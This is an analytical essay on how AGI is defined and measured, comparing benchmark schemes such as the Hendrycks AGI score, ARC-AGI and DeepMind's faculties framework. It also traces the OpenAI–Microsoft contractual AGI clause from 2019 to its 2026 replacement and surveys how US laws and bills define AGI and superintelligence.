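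In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define an AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of "a well-educated adult". They take their list of tasks from psychology and test for AGI with adapted versions of the tests that psychologists give to people.

The list comes from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of intelligence, which psychologists developed by giving people many different mental tests and finding which results tend to rise and fall together. The theory has general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as short-term memory below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) points out that a standard list by the psychologist Kevin McGrew has 16 broad abilities, and that the AGI definition leaves out six physical or sensory ones. McGrew co-authored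 the definition, so the omission was deliberate. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted to measure mental abilities rather than sensory or physical ones.

They ended up with ten domains, each worth ten points, and a total of 100 means AGI.

| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge | Predict what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
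| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a problem about dice | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip that fits a set of constraints | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall a film from last weekend | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
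| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Repeat a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Draw circles quickly with a mouse | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 scored full marks for mathematics and zero for storing new memories, a pattern that researchers call "jagged". Hendrycks and colleagues consider memory perhaps the most significant obstacle to AGI, because a system that can't keep learning has to relearn the context in every conversation.

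The definition is a set of task descriptions rather than a fixed set of questions, and anyone can grade a model against it by hand using the best tests available. This makes it harder for a company to raise its model's score by training on the answers. But two graders can give the same model different scores, which Hendrycks and colleagues accept. They suggest that readers decide for themselves whether a grader's judgement is reasonable.

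The threshold is higher than the phrase "well-educated adult" suggests, because a score of 100 requires mastery of every domain. Many graduates can't do calculus or reproduce a rhythm, so they would not reach the threshold for AGI.

Hendrycks and colleagues weight the domains equally to reward breadth, and they say that other weights could be reasonable. Some of the weights within domains are odd. For example, planning is worth one point out of 100, the same as moving a mouse pointer quickly. The choice of weights can also determine the outcome in advance. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) draws on the same psychological theory but gives half the weight in its measure of generality to sensing and moving. An AI with perfect reasoning and no body could score at most 50% on that measure, but it could score 100% on the one from Hendrycks and colleagues.

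*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) makes a similar criticism of the whole approach. People who want to announce AGI don't control the psychological theory, which is an advantage. But somebody still has to decide how to adapt human tests to machines, how to weight and add up the domains, and what kind of memory to allow.

Whether a grader counts stored notes as memory could change a system's score by ten points. Suppose an assistant keeps notes in a file and reads them before each conversation, so it can correctly tell a user what they discussed yesterday. That would be enough under Google DeepMind's first principle, under which only results matter. Hendrycks and colleagues are warier. They use the term "capability contortion" for a system using one strength to hide a weakness, and their main example is an AI that rereads a huge amount of text because it can't store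 new memories. They argue that this takes a lot of computation and fails on tasks that need weeks of accumulated context. If so, a long enough test would reveal the weakness without anyone having to look inside the system. A short test wouldn't, so the grader would have to decide whether the notes count as memory.

### How to combine uneven abilities

Suppose an AI scores 90% in nine domains and zero in the tenth. Its arithmetic mean is 9 × 90 / 10 = 81%, but its geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together, is zero. The same test results therefore make the AI look close to human level or useless, depending on which mean is used.

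Hendrycks and colleagues use the arithmetic mean but warn that it could be misleading. They write that an AI with an AGI score of 90% and no long-term memory would have a form of amnesia that severely limits it. They recommend publishing all ten results along with the total.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, thought that the total itself should punish such gaps. He used a family of averages that includes both of the means above. For *n* scores *s*, the average is

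*M*(*p*) = [(*s*₁^*p* + … + *s*ₙ^*p*) / *n*]^(1/*p*)

The number *p* controls how far a strength can make up for a weakness. At *p* = 1, the formula gives the arithmetic mean. As *p* approaches zero it gives the geometric mean, and at −1 it gives the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down even more. As *p* falls further, the result approaches the lowest score. Instead of picking one value, Fourati averaged the results for every *p* between −1 and 1.

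| Model | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Fourati's combined score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 27% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 16% | 0% | 24% |

(Fourati has 58% for GPT-5 where Hendrycks and colleagues now have 57%.)

GPT-5's geometric mean should be zero, since it scored zero for storing memories. Fourati got 16% because he replaced every zero with a millionth to keep the mean from being zero. If he had used one hundredth instead, the same results would give about 39%. The 16% therefore mostly reflects the replacement value he chose, though his combined score is less sensitive to this choice.

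Strict averages also change differently as models improve. Fourati imagined a future model identical to GPT-5 except for a score of 30% in memory storage. Its arithmetic mean would rise only three points, from 58% to 61%, but its geometric mean would rise from 16% to about 55%. A model with full marks in nine domains and none in the tenth would get a combined score of slightly under 40%. The combined score would rise slowly for years and then jump, while the arithmetic mean would rise steadily.

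Fourati supports his measure by noting that it is closer than the ordinary average to the same models' scores on some hard reasoning tests. His measure gives GPT-5 24%, near the 10–18% that versions of it scored on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, and gives GPT-4 7%, near its 6% on a different test. This is weak evidence, because it covers only two models, each compared with a different test, and there is no reason a percentage on a puzzle set should equal a percentage of general intelligence.

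His better argument is that abilities depend on each other, so a serious weakness in one limits what a system can do with the rest. But this argument can be taken too far. A deaf adult who scored zero in auditory processing and full marks in everything else would get a geometric mean of zero, though nobody would doubt that person's general intelligence. It probably makes more sense to ask which weaknesses a system can work around, since people can do most jobs without hearing but very few without remembering the previous week.

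*The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) uses thresholds instead of averages. A system reaches a level only if it passes a separate threshold in each family of tasks, such as reasoning, memory and social interaction, and its lowest score in a family counts as its result there. A strength therefore cannot offset a weakness, but a lower threshold for hearing than for memory would accommodate the deaf adult. The drawback is that someone has to justify every threshold.

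### Google DeepMind's framework of 2026

Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) also decline to produce a single number in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*. Their Google DeepMind framework addresses what to test and how, which the levels left open. Three of its contributors, including Shane Legg, had worked on the levels.

The framework divides cognition into ten "faculties". Eight are basic: perception, generation (of speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. The remaining two, problem solving and social cognition, combine the others. Evaluators would then work in three stages:

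1. Test the AI on many tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be secret, so that no developer can train on them, and an independent party should check both tasks and results.
2. Give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a large sample of people.
3. For each faculty, work out what percentage of those people the AI beats, and draw the ten results as a profile.

The framework differs most from the levels in the people it compares AI with. Burnell and colleagues want a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school, whereas the levels use a separate group of skilled people for each task. This makes "better than half of people" a much lower standard in the framework for any skill that most people never learn. Most adults can't program, for example, so an AI that wrote a simple working program would beat the median adult, but under the levels it would have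 to beat the median programmer.

For basic faculties such as attention, the median might be a higher bar than it looks. Burnell and colleagues describe a system above the median in all ten faculties as able to match at least half of the human sample. But few people are above the median in all ten, so such a system would be a better all-rounder than the typical person. If the faculties were unrelated, only about one person in a thousand (1 in 2¹⁰) would meet that standard. Human abilities tend to go together, so the real share must be larger, but it is surely well under half.

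The framework overlaps only partly with Hendrycks and colleagues' ten domains. Speed is worth ten points in the AGI score but isn't a faculty in the framework, because it depends partly on hardware. Attention and metacognition are faculties in the framework but not domains in the AGI score. The framework includes motor control as a form of generation, while the levels treat it as optional and the AGI score leaves it out. Both lists are presented as based on decades of research on the human mind, so that research evidently doesn't determine a single list.

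Unlike Hendrycks and colleagues, Burnell and colleagues would test a system together with any aids built into it, such as notes and software tools, because developers often don't disclose the parts and may not be able to separate them. They admit that this creates problems. If an AI can search the internet during a history quiz, the quiz no longer measures its memory. A model can also seem more intelligent when only the software around it has changed. At a minimum, they say, the human sample should have the same tools.

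The paper profiles three imaginary systems and reports no results for real ones. Burnell and colleagues found too few good tests of learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition, and many of the good tests in other areas are public, so models may have seen the answers. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, a blog post published with the framework, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a competition on the data-science site Kaggle to build the evaluations. Burnell and colleagues also don't specify which profile would count as AGI. A system well below people in any faculty would clearly lack human generality, but they would want further scrutiny even of a system at the 99th percentile in all ten before anyone drew conclusions.

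### Intelligence as efficient learning

François Chollet, an AI researcher, thinks that a list of skills is the wrong thing to measure. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. A developer can make a system good at almost any task by building in enough knowledge or supplying enough practice, and its skill then tells us little about how it would cope with something new. Without the technical detail, his measure amounts to

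intelligence ≈ average over many tasks of (skill reached × difficulty of generalising) / (prior knowledge + experience)

Two programs might start with the same built-in knowledge and reach the same standard at an unfamiliar game, one after 50 rounds of practice and the other after five million. They would get the same score on a test of skill, but on Chollet's definition the first is far more intelligent. He also wanted researchers to compare general AI with humans, and to make the comparison fair by giving the AI similar prior knowledge.

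The ARC-AGI tests put this idea into practice. In the first version, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles need little knowledge beyond basic ideas such as objects and counting, and each has a different rule, so memorised answers shouldn't help. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the grids with small interactive games that come without instructions. The player must work out both the goal and how to reach it, and the score depends on how many actions it takes. ARC Prize, which runs the tests, says in *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* that the games isolate the ability to deal with novelty and ambiguity, to plan and to adapt.

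*ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*, a blog post from spring 2026, gives scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7, against 100% for people. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored far higher that September.

A high score is still ambiguous by Chollet's own definition, because the tests limit how much a system practices during the test but not beforehand. A developer could train a model on millions of similar home-made puzzles, and evaluators couldn't tell from the score. To apply the formula properly, they would need to know everything that went into the denominator, which AI companies rarely disclose.

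*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, questions the definition itself. It accepts that learning new skills efficiently is a sign of intelligence but doubts that everything people mean by the word reduces to it. An AI that had learned every skill people have, using enormous resources, would be inefficient in Chollet's sense, yet most employers wouldn't care. Hendrycks and colleagues give efficient learning a much smaller role. They count the kind of abstract reasoning in the ARC puzzles under on-the-spot reasoning, which as a whole is worth ten points out of 100, so an AI could get a perfect ARC score and still have an AGI score far below 100.

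### OpenAI's five steps

In July 2024, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had shown its staff its own five-step scale. The steps are chatbots, "reasoners" that solve problems as well as a person with a doctorate, agents that can act for a user, "innovators" that help with invention, and AI that can do the work of an organisation. OpenAI placed itself on the first step, close to the second.

These steps describe different kinds of system rather than increasing amounts of one ability, so AI might not reach them in order. A model could contribute to an invention before it could reliably book a holiday. The reported scale included no test for reaching each step, which left OpenAI to decide when one had been reached.

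### Dates and positions on a scale

| Scheme | Compared with | Who chose the tasks | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Levels of AGI | Skilled adults, a different group for each task | Nobody yet | A level from 0 to 5 |
| AGI score | A well-educated adult who has mastered every domain | The definition's authors, from a psychological theory | A percentage, with AGI at 100% |
| Framework of 2026 | A representative sample of adults with secondary education | Google DeepMind chose the faculties; others are helping to build the tests | Ten percentiles |
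| ARC-AGI tests | People who are new to the puzzles or games | The tests' designers | A percentage, with no mark for AGI |
| OpenAI's five steps | For the second step, a person with a doctorate | OpenAI | A step from 1 to 5 |

Of these schemes, only the AGI score allows a single date for the arrival of AGI. Google DeepMind's levels allow several, because every general level from Emerging upwards has "AGI" or "superintelligence" in its name. Emerging AGI had already arrived by 2023 on that scale, and forecasters who use it have to say which level they mean.

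Even the AGI score gives a date only when someone grades a model. In October 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues thought a score of 100% was unlikely within a year. In August 2026, their website still had scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, though newer models had overtaken both.

The choice of average would also affect the projected date of AGI. Between the release of GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025, the AGI score rose from 27% to 57%. If it kept rising at the same rate, it would reach 100% in early 2029. Fourati's score rose from 7% to 24% over the same period, and a straight line through those two points reaches 100% in mid-2036. Neither line is a serious forecast, since each rests on two models and Fourati's score would jump as soon as AI could store even a few memories. But both lines use the same test results, so the seven-year gap between them comes entirely from how the results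 are averaged.

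## The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

For almost seven years, a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft made valuable rights depend on whether OpenAI had reached AGI. Researchers who disagree about where AGI begins can publish a range or a profile of scores, but the companies needed a yes or a no. A clause like this has to include a definition of AGI, someone to decide whether it has been reached, a consequence, and a way to settle disputes. The companies reworked these parts in 2023 and 2025, and in April 2026 they replaced the arrangement with fixed dates.

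### The contract of 2019

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes OpenAI's public statement that it planned to license "some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. The contract became public only in May 2026, as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft. According to The Verge's *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), the 36-page agreement defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work".

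This is the definition in OpenAI's charter, changed from plural to singular, and it leaves the charter's other uncertainties unresolved. The singular may just be a drafter's habit, but it supports the strict reading, on which one system has to do all the work. That would have mattered if OpenAI had ever claimed AGI based on separate models for law, animation and accounts.

OpenAI's nonprofit board had the power to decide when the company had reached AGI. The terms that OpenAI offered investors in 2018 made clear that the board's duties were to the nonprofit alone. One party to the contract would therefore decide whether an event had occurred that would cost the other party money. VentureBeat reported a warning that this structure could lead to big disputes with Microsoft, and noted that OpenAI had described the first AGI as "just a point along the continuum of intelligence". That description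 made AGI hard to use as a contract term, because the board would have had to choose the point.

Accounts differ on what Microsoft would lose under the clause. Willison says its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would become void. Futurism, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the partnership would end and Microsoft would lose access to future products. The Sun (Malaysia), citing the technology news site The Information, reported that Microsoft would lose access only to the AGI technology. The narrowest version is the most likely. It fits the 2019 announcement, which offered only "pre-AGI" technology, and a June 2025 Wired account that said Microsoft would keep its rights to everything OpenAI had made before the milestone.

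None of these accounts mentions an arbitrator or an appeal. Microsoft could presumably have sued, but because the contract left the decision to the board, a court might have asked only whether the board had acted honestly, not whether the system was AGI.

### Why both companies signed

Microsoft's executives had doubts about OpenAI roughly two years before the contract. The Indian Express' *How Amazon may have pushed Microsoft into backing OpenAI years before ChatGPT* describes emails from 2017, when Sam Altman was asking for computing worth about $300 million at list prices to train a program for the video game Dota 2. Satya Nadella wrote that he couldn't tell what research OpenAI was doing or how it would help Microsoft. Harry Shum, another executive, had visited about a year earlier and seen no immediate breakthrough in AGI. But the executives also feared that OpenAI might "storm off to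 Amazon". The emails are evidence of these early attitudes, but they predate the contract and so don't show why anyone accepted the clause. The Decoder's *Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030* addresses the clause directly, reporting that "everyone laughed at" it at the time.

OpenAI's founders took the possibility of AGI much more seriously. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) includes a 2017 email in which two of them, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, told Musk that OpenAI's goal was to avoid "an AGI dictatorship" and that they would not accept a structure in which he could become the dictator. A year later, Musk told Altman that the company needed billions of dollars a year to matter. The clause let OpenAI take the money it needed from a giant company without giving that company AGI, the technology its founders least wanted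 one owner to control.

An invented example shows how such a clause can suit both sides. Suppose rights to AGI would be worth $100 billion to whichever company held them, and the rest of the partnership is worth $10 billion to Microsoft. OpenAI puts the chance that its board will declare AGI during the contract at 50%, and Microsoft puts it at 2%. The clause is then worth $50 billion to OpenAI, but Microsoft expects it to cost only $2 billion. Microsoft therefore expects to come out $8 billion ahead, and OpenAI gets the clause it wanted most.

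Now let Microsoft's estimate rise while OpenAI's stays at 50%.

| Microsoft's estimate | Expected cost of the clause to Microsoft | Value of the whole deal to Microsoft | Least OpenAI would accept to drop the clause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | $2 billion | $8 billion | $50 billion |
| 10% | $10 billion | Nothing | $50 billion |
| 30% | $30 billion | A loss of $20 billion | $50 billion |
| 50% | $50 billion | A loss of $40 billion | $50 billion |

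If Microsoft's estimate is above 10%, it regrets the deal. But until the estimate reaches 50%, Microsoft can't pay OpenAI to remove the clause, because the most it would offer is less than the least OpenAI would accept. At 30%, for example, the gap is $20 billion. Microsoft would need to offer something other than money, preferably something that costs it little and that OpenAI badly wants.

By 2025, OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose. Microsoft withheld its consent and asked OpenAI to remove the clause. In the example, if that consent were worth $25 billion to OpenAI, the two sides could settle at 30%, with Microsoft adding between $25 billion and $30 billion in other concessions.

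The example departs from the real history in one respect. Nadella never came to share Altman's view that AGI was near. In 2025 he still dismissed such claims as hype, yet Microsoft wanted the clause removed. Its position makes sense because the contract depended on what OpenAI's board would declare, not on AGI as Nadella understood it, and a sceptic could reasonably think that AGI was far away but a declaration was quite likely. The stakes had also grown, since even a 2% risk of losing the rights is expensive when they are worth a trillion dollars.

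The companies' 2019 agreement is also weaker evidence that vague terms are useful than it seems. OpenAI and Microsoft could have made the same trade over an exactly defined event, as long as they disagreed about its probability, just as two people who expect different weather can bet on rainfall measured to the millimetre. The vagueness did save them from writing an exact definition. It may also have widened the gap between their estimates, if each was picturing a different event.

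### "Sufficient AGI"

When Microsoft invested another $10 billion in 2023, the companies added a second test, which they called "sufficient AGI". Its reported terms differed from the press's later summary, "AGI means $100 billion in profits".

OpenAI had capped what its early investors could earn. According to The Information, whose report Willison quotes, "sufficient AGI" meant systems with "the ability to generate the maximum total profits" that those investors could claim, about $100 billion. The Decoder, also relying on The Information, gives Microsoft's maximum as $92 billion at the time, and higher later. The two figures are compatible, since Microsoft was by far the largest of these investors. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reports the same $92 billion from Microsoft planning documents from early 2023, which came out at the Musk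 trial. Microsoft had invested about $13 billion by then, so it was aiming for a return of roughly seven times that amount.

Because the test is linked to the cap, its logic is commercial and has little to do with intelligence. Microsoft's exclusive rights would end once OpenAI had technology good enough to pay off its early investors in full. The profits only had to be achievable, not already earned, so nobody could have settled the question from OpenAI's accounts. Someone would have had to forecast what customers would pay, how much the computing would cost and how soon competitors would sell something similar.

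If OpenAI had a model that could do the work of a million office staff at a profit of $10,000 a year for each, it would take ten years to make $100 billion. Whether the model was "capable" of this in its first year would depend on whether rivals could undercut it in the second, which nobody can learn by testing the model. A system could therefore be AGI under the charter and fail the profit test because competitors had equally good ones. A system could also pass the profit test without being AGI under the charter. Google's parent company, Alphabet, made a profit of about $100 billion in 2024, mostly from search and advertising.

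OpenAI's board could apply the 2019 definition without Microsoft. The 2023 test required Microsoft's approval, but reports disagree about what Microsoft had to approve. The Decoder reported that it was the methodology, which would let Microsoft help decide how AGI would be assessed but not reject a result it disliked. Wired reported that Microsoft had to approve the determination itself, which amounts to a veto.

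Reports also differ on whether the second test replaced the first or was added to it. The Information wrote that OpenAI would achieve AGI "only when" it had systems with this earning power, which suggests that the second test replaced the first. The Decoder describes the original clause as "expanded", and Wired described two separate tests. The companies' behaviour supports the view that both tests applied. If the only remaining test had needed Microsoft's agreement, Microsoft would have had little reason to hold up OpenAI's restructuring in 2025 to get rid of the clause.

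The Decoder, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the contract also barred Microsoft from developing its own AGI until 2030. Microsoft was still building its own models, including a family of cheaper ones called Phi, and had hired Mustafa Suleyman to reduce its dependence on OpenAI. Nobody would call a small, cheap model AGI, but if Microsoft had kept improving its models, it would eventually have had to ask whether the next one broke the contract, with no clear way to tell from the definition.

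### Reasons to avoid precision

Once a contract depends on the meaning of AGI, anything either company publishes about AGI can become evidence. In his first lawsuit against OpenAI, filed in a California state court in February 2024, Musk claimed that GPT-4 was already AGI and therefore outside Microsoft's licence. As evidence, he cited a 2023 paper in which Microsoft's own researchers suggested that GPT-4 could reasonably count as an early, incomplete version of AGI.

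Musk's claim that GPT-4 was AGI was weak under the contract's definition, because GPT-4 could not do most paid work better than people. Among the capability definitions, Google DeepMind's "Emerging AGI" category would have helped him, while the AGI score of 27% that GPT-4 later received would have hurt him. A judge would have had to choose between these definitions or defer to OpenAI's board.

No judge had to decide what counts as AGI, because Musk dropped the case in June 2024. He sued again in federal court that August, but by the trial in spring 2026 the main dispute was about charity law. In Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*, Musk's lawyer argues that his $38 million in early donations created a charitable trust, and that OpenAI breached it by becoming a for-profit business. Musk wanted $150 billion in damages from OpenAI and Microsoft. On 18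 May 2026 the court dismissed his claims because he had filed them too late, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The outcome did not clarify the meaning of AGI, though the trial did put the 2019 contract on the public record.

OpenAI's own wording also shifted during the case. Its counterclaims against Musk described AGI as "artificial intelligence with the ability to outperform humans" (OpenAI, 2025). This description omits "highly autonomous" and "most economically valuable work", so a chess program would qualify. The phrase was surely a lawyer's shorthand for general readers, not a new definition, but an opponent could use it against OpenAI in a dispute about whether the company had reached AGI.

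In the best-known case of apparent reluctance, Wired reported in June 2025 that OpenAI had not released a staff paper called "Five Levels of General AI Capabilities", which elaborated on the five-step scale Bloomberg had described the year before. Some of Wired's sources said that people at the company had raised the Microsoft partnership as a reason to hold the paper back. OpenAI disputed that explanation.

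The motive is plausible whatever happened in this instance. If OpenAI published a scale that rated its best model at the second step, and its board declared AGI six months later, Microsoft could cite the rating to dispute the declaration. A scale that put AGI at a low step would alarm Microsoft immediately. The version that reached the press in 2024 avoided both problems because it didn't mark any step as AGI. Fortune (2024) asked whether AGI belonged at the fourth step, where AI helps with inventions, or at some sixth step that OpenAI had yet to announce. Leaving this unspecified is a defect in a research scale, but it let OpenAI put off deciding where AGI began for the purposes of its contract with Microsoft.

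Unnamed sources and a denial are thin evidence that the clause suppressed this particular paper. Even if it didn't, OpenAI had an incentive to avoid precise statements about AGI, because each one would have limited its freedom to say later what the term had meant.

### From an expert panel to fixed dates

In 2025, negotiators considered replacing "AGI" in the contract with "artificial superintelligence", according to The Decoder. This would have set a later trigger, one less likely to be reached before the contract expired, but the new term would have been just as hard to apply.

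In *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership*, OpenAI (2025) announced that the companies had agreed to have an independent expert panel verify any declaration of AGI. TechRadar attributed the change to Microsoft's discomfort with OpenAI's nearly arbitrary control over its future. The panel could only verify a declaration, so OpenAI would still have to make one first. In the announcement, OpenAI did not name the panel's members or explain how the companies would choose them or what standard of proof the panel would apply.

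The companies also changed what would happen after a finding of AGI:

- Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including models made after AGI.
- Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first.
- OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI, though it could spread the payments over a longer period.
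- Microsoft's exclusive rights, including the exclusive right to host OpenAI's programming interface on its Azure cloud, would also last until AGI.

These changes probably reassured Microsoft more than the panel did. In the invented example, if Microsoft kept the most valuable rights after AGI, the amount at stake might fall from $100 billion to $20 billion. At an estimated probability of 30%, the clause would then have an expected cost to Microsoft of $6 billion, and its $10 billion partnership would be worth having again, regardless of who decided whether AGI had been reached.

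A lot of money still depended on the panel's decision. At the 20% share that The Information reported, OpenAI would owe Microsoft $10 billion on every $50 billion of revenue. This gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to hope that the panel would disagree.

The arrangement lasted six months. On 27 February 2026, the day OpenAI announced new funding and a partnership with Amazon, it issued a joint statement with Microsoft confirming that their existing terms still applied, including the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it (OpenAI, 2026). Two months later, the companies amended the contract again. In *The next phase of the Microsoft OpenAI partnership*, OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage but with a cap on the total. Microsoft's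 licence would still run until 2032, but it would no longer be exclusive, and Microsoft would stop sharing its own revenue with OpenAI.

The announcement doesn't mention AGI. Willison and The Verge both took the phrase about technology progress to mean that the clause was no longer in effect. They inferred this from a summary, and the companies didn't announce that they had deleted a definition. But a finding of AGI would probably have no effect, because each right or payment that had depended on one now had a fixed date or a limit, or ended immediately.

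| Version | Test | Who decided | Main consequence | If the companies disagreed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | A highly autonomous system better than humans at most economically valuable work | OpenAI's board | Microsoft would have no rights to the AGI | No known procedure |
| "Sufficient AGI", 2023 | AI able to earn the early investors' maximum profits | OpenAI's board, with Microsoft's approval of at least the method | Microsoft's exclusive rights would end | Microsoft could withhold approval |
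| October 2025 | The contract's definition of AGI | OpenAI, then an expert panel | Revenue sharing, exclusivity and research rights would end | The panel would rule |
| April 2026 | None | Nobody | Rights and payments end on fixed dates | Nothing about AGI left to dispute |

OpenAI and Microsoft presented the change as adding predictability, which suggests one reason for it. A company preparing to go public would find it hard to explain that a large part of its future costs depended on how a panel interpreted the word "most". OpenAI also gave up the chance to stop paying Microsoft before 2030 by declaring AGI.

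### Triggers that outsiders can check

Investors in other fields avoid this trouble when they write contracts about uncertain events, mostly by choosing events that an outsider can observe. An insurer sells a catastrophe bond to investors, who earn high interest but lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster happens. Some of these bonds use the insurer's own losses as the trigger, which take months to add up and which the insurer knows more about than the investors do. Others use a physical measurement that investors can check within days, such as the air pressure in a hurricane or the magnitude of an earthquake.

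An exact trigger can miss what people care about. Jamaica had a $150 million bond with an air-pressure trigger when Hurricane Beryl damaged the island in July 2024. The pressure didn't fall low enough, so the bond paid nothing. It paid in full after the much stronger Hurricane Melissa in October 2025. Insurers call this mismatch "basis risk", and it is one reason many bonds still use actual losses as their trigger.

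The "Sufficient AGI" test carried basis risk because profits are only loosely related to general intelligence. A system could have met the test without being generally intelligent, or failed it despite being generally intelligent. The test also depended on potential profits, which nobody could have measured directly. A test of profits actually earned would have been measurable but would still have carried the basis risk.

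Deals that tie payments to the approval of new drugs solve the problem of the judge differently, by relying on an existing regulator. When Bristol Myers Squibb bought Celgene in 2019, it promised Celgene's shareholders an extra $9 a share if the US drug regulator approved three medicines by certain dates. The regulator approved one of them in February 2021, about five weeks late, and the shareholders got nothing. Nobody could dispute the date, but the shareholders' representatives sued, claiming that the company had deliberately moved slowly to avoid paying.

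Better triggers therefore don't prevent disputes, but they change what the parties argue about. Celgene's shareholders argued about how hard a company had tried, which a court can investigate by reading emails and comparing timetables. OpenAI and Microsoft would have had to argue about what "AGI" meant. They also couldn't rely on a regulator's decision, since no public body approves systems as AGI. Their expert panel was an attempt to create a substitute regulator for a single contract, but it had neither the published rules nor the record of past decisions that make a drug regulator fairly predictable.

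The companies did find an observable trigger for one part of the October 2025 agreement. Microsoft could now pursue AGI on its own, but if it used OpenAI's technology to do so before a declaration of AGI, its models had to stay within limits on computing power. Anyone with access to the records can add up the computation used in a training run. Computation is a crude measure of a model's capability, but the companies could apply the limits without agreeing on what AGI means.

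OpenAI's contract with another investor, Amazon, may also include an AGI condition. In February 2026, Amazon promised OpenAI $50 billion, including $35 billion that it would provide only when OpenAI met certain conditions. Reuters reported that some of Amazon's money may depend on OpenAI either going public or reaching AGI. A declaration of AGI meant that Microsoft would lose rights, and it would require Amazon to pay, so OpenAI would have a financial reason to declare AGI in both cases.

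Leaving the Amazon condition vague is nevertheless much safer, because a public offering would also satisfy it. An offering happens on a known day, and if it came first, nobody would need to decide whether OpenAI had reached AGI. The meaning of AGI would matter only if OpenAI claimed to have reached it before going public and asked Amazon for the money. It is unclear whether the condition still applies, or who would judge such a claim.

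## AGI in statutes, official reports and diplomacy

No public body certifies AGI, but lawmakers and officials, especially in the United States, have begun to use the terms "AGI" and "superintelligence" in official texts. Their definitions vary widely, and so do the consequences that depend on them.

| Text | Term | Test | What depends on it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US–China Commission's report, 2024 | AGI | Human level or better in all cognitive domains | Nothing; it is advice |
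| US defence act for fiscal 2026 | AGI | Not needed for the committee's work | A study and a report |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill, 2025 | Superintelligence | Human level or better in most domains, plus two other conditions | Government research |
| Same bill | Advanced AI | Computation used in training | Fines |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | General-purpose AI model | Competence at a wide range of tasks | Duties and fines |
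| California's frontier AI law, 2025 | Frontier model | Computation used in training | Duties and fines |
| Sanders–Casar bill, 2026 | Superintelligence | Better than people in most domains, or able to destroy or disempower humanity | A ban, with prison terms |
| Trump's executive order, September 2026 | Super Intelligence | Any AI, as a 2020 law defines it | The wording of government documents |
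| White House accord, September 2026 | Super Intelligence in the title, frontier models in the commitments | Left to the companies | Voluntary controls and audits |

### Texts that name AGI or superintelligence

In November 2024, the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, put AGI at the top of its yearly recommendations. It asked Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, with long-term contracts for AI companies and a priority claim on supplies. The Commission defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains" that would also surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. An AI that only equalled the best people would meet the first threshold but not the second. The discrepancy did no harm, because the Commission can only advise, and even if Congress had agreed, the first years of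 spending on chips and electricity would have looked much the same under either threshold.

Congress did put AGI into law a year later, in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026. The act required the Pentagon to set up an AI Futures Steering Committee, led by the deputy secretary of defence and the vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The committee must study technologies that could lead to AGI, track what adversaries are doing, and propose how the military should adopt and control AI more advanced than any that exists today. Its report is due by 31 January 2027. The committee can do all this without deciding whether any particular system is AGI.

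Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill from September 2025, defines "artificial superintelligence." To qualify, an AI would have to work on its own for long periods towards broad goals, "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities" in most domains or tasks, and be potentially able to change itself in ways that escape human control. An AI that someone could easily modify to meet all three conditions would also qualify.

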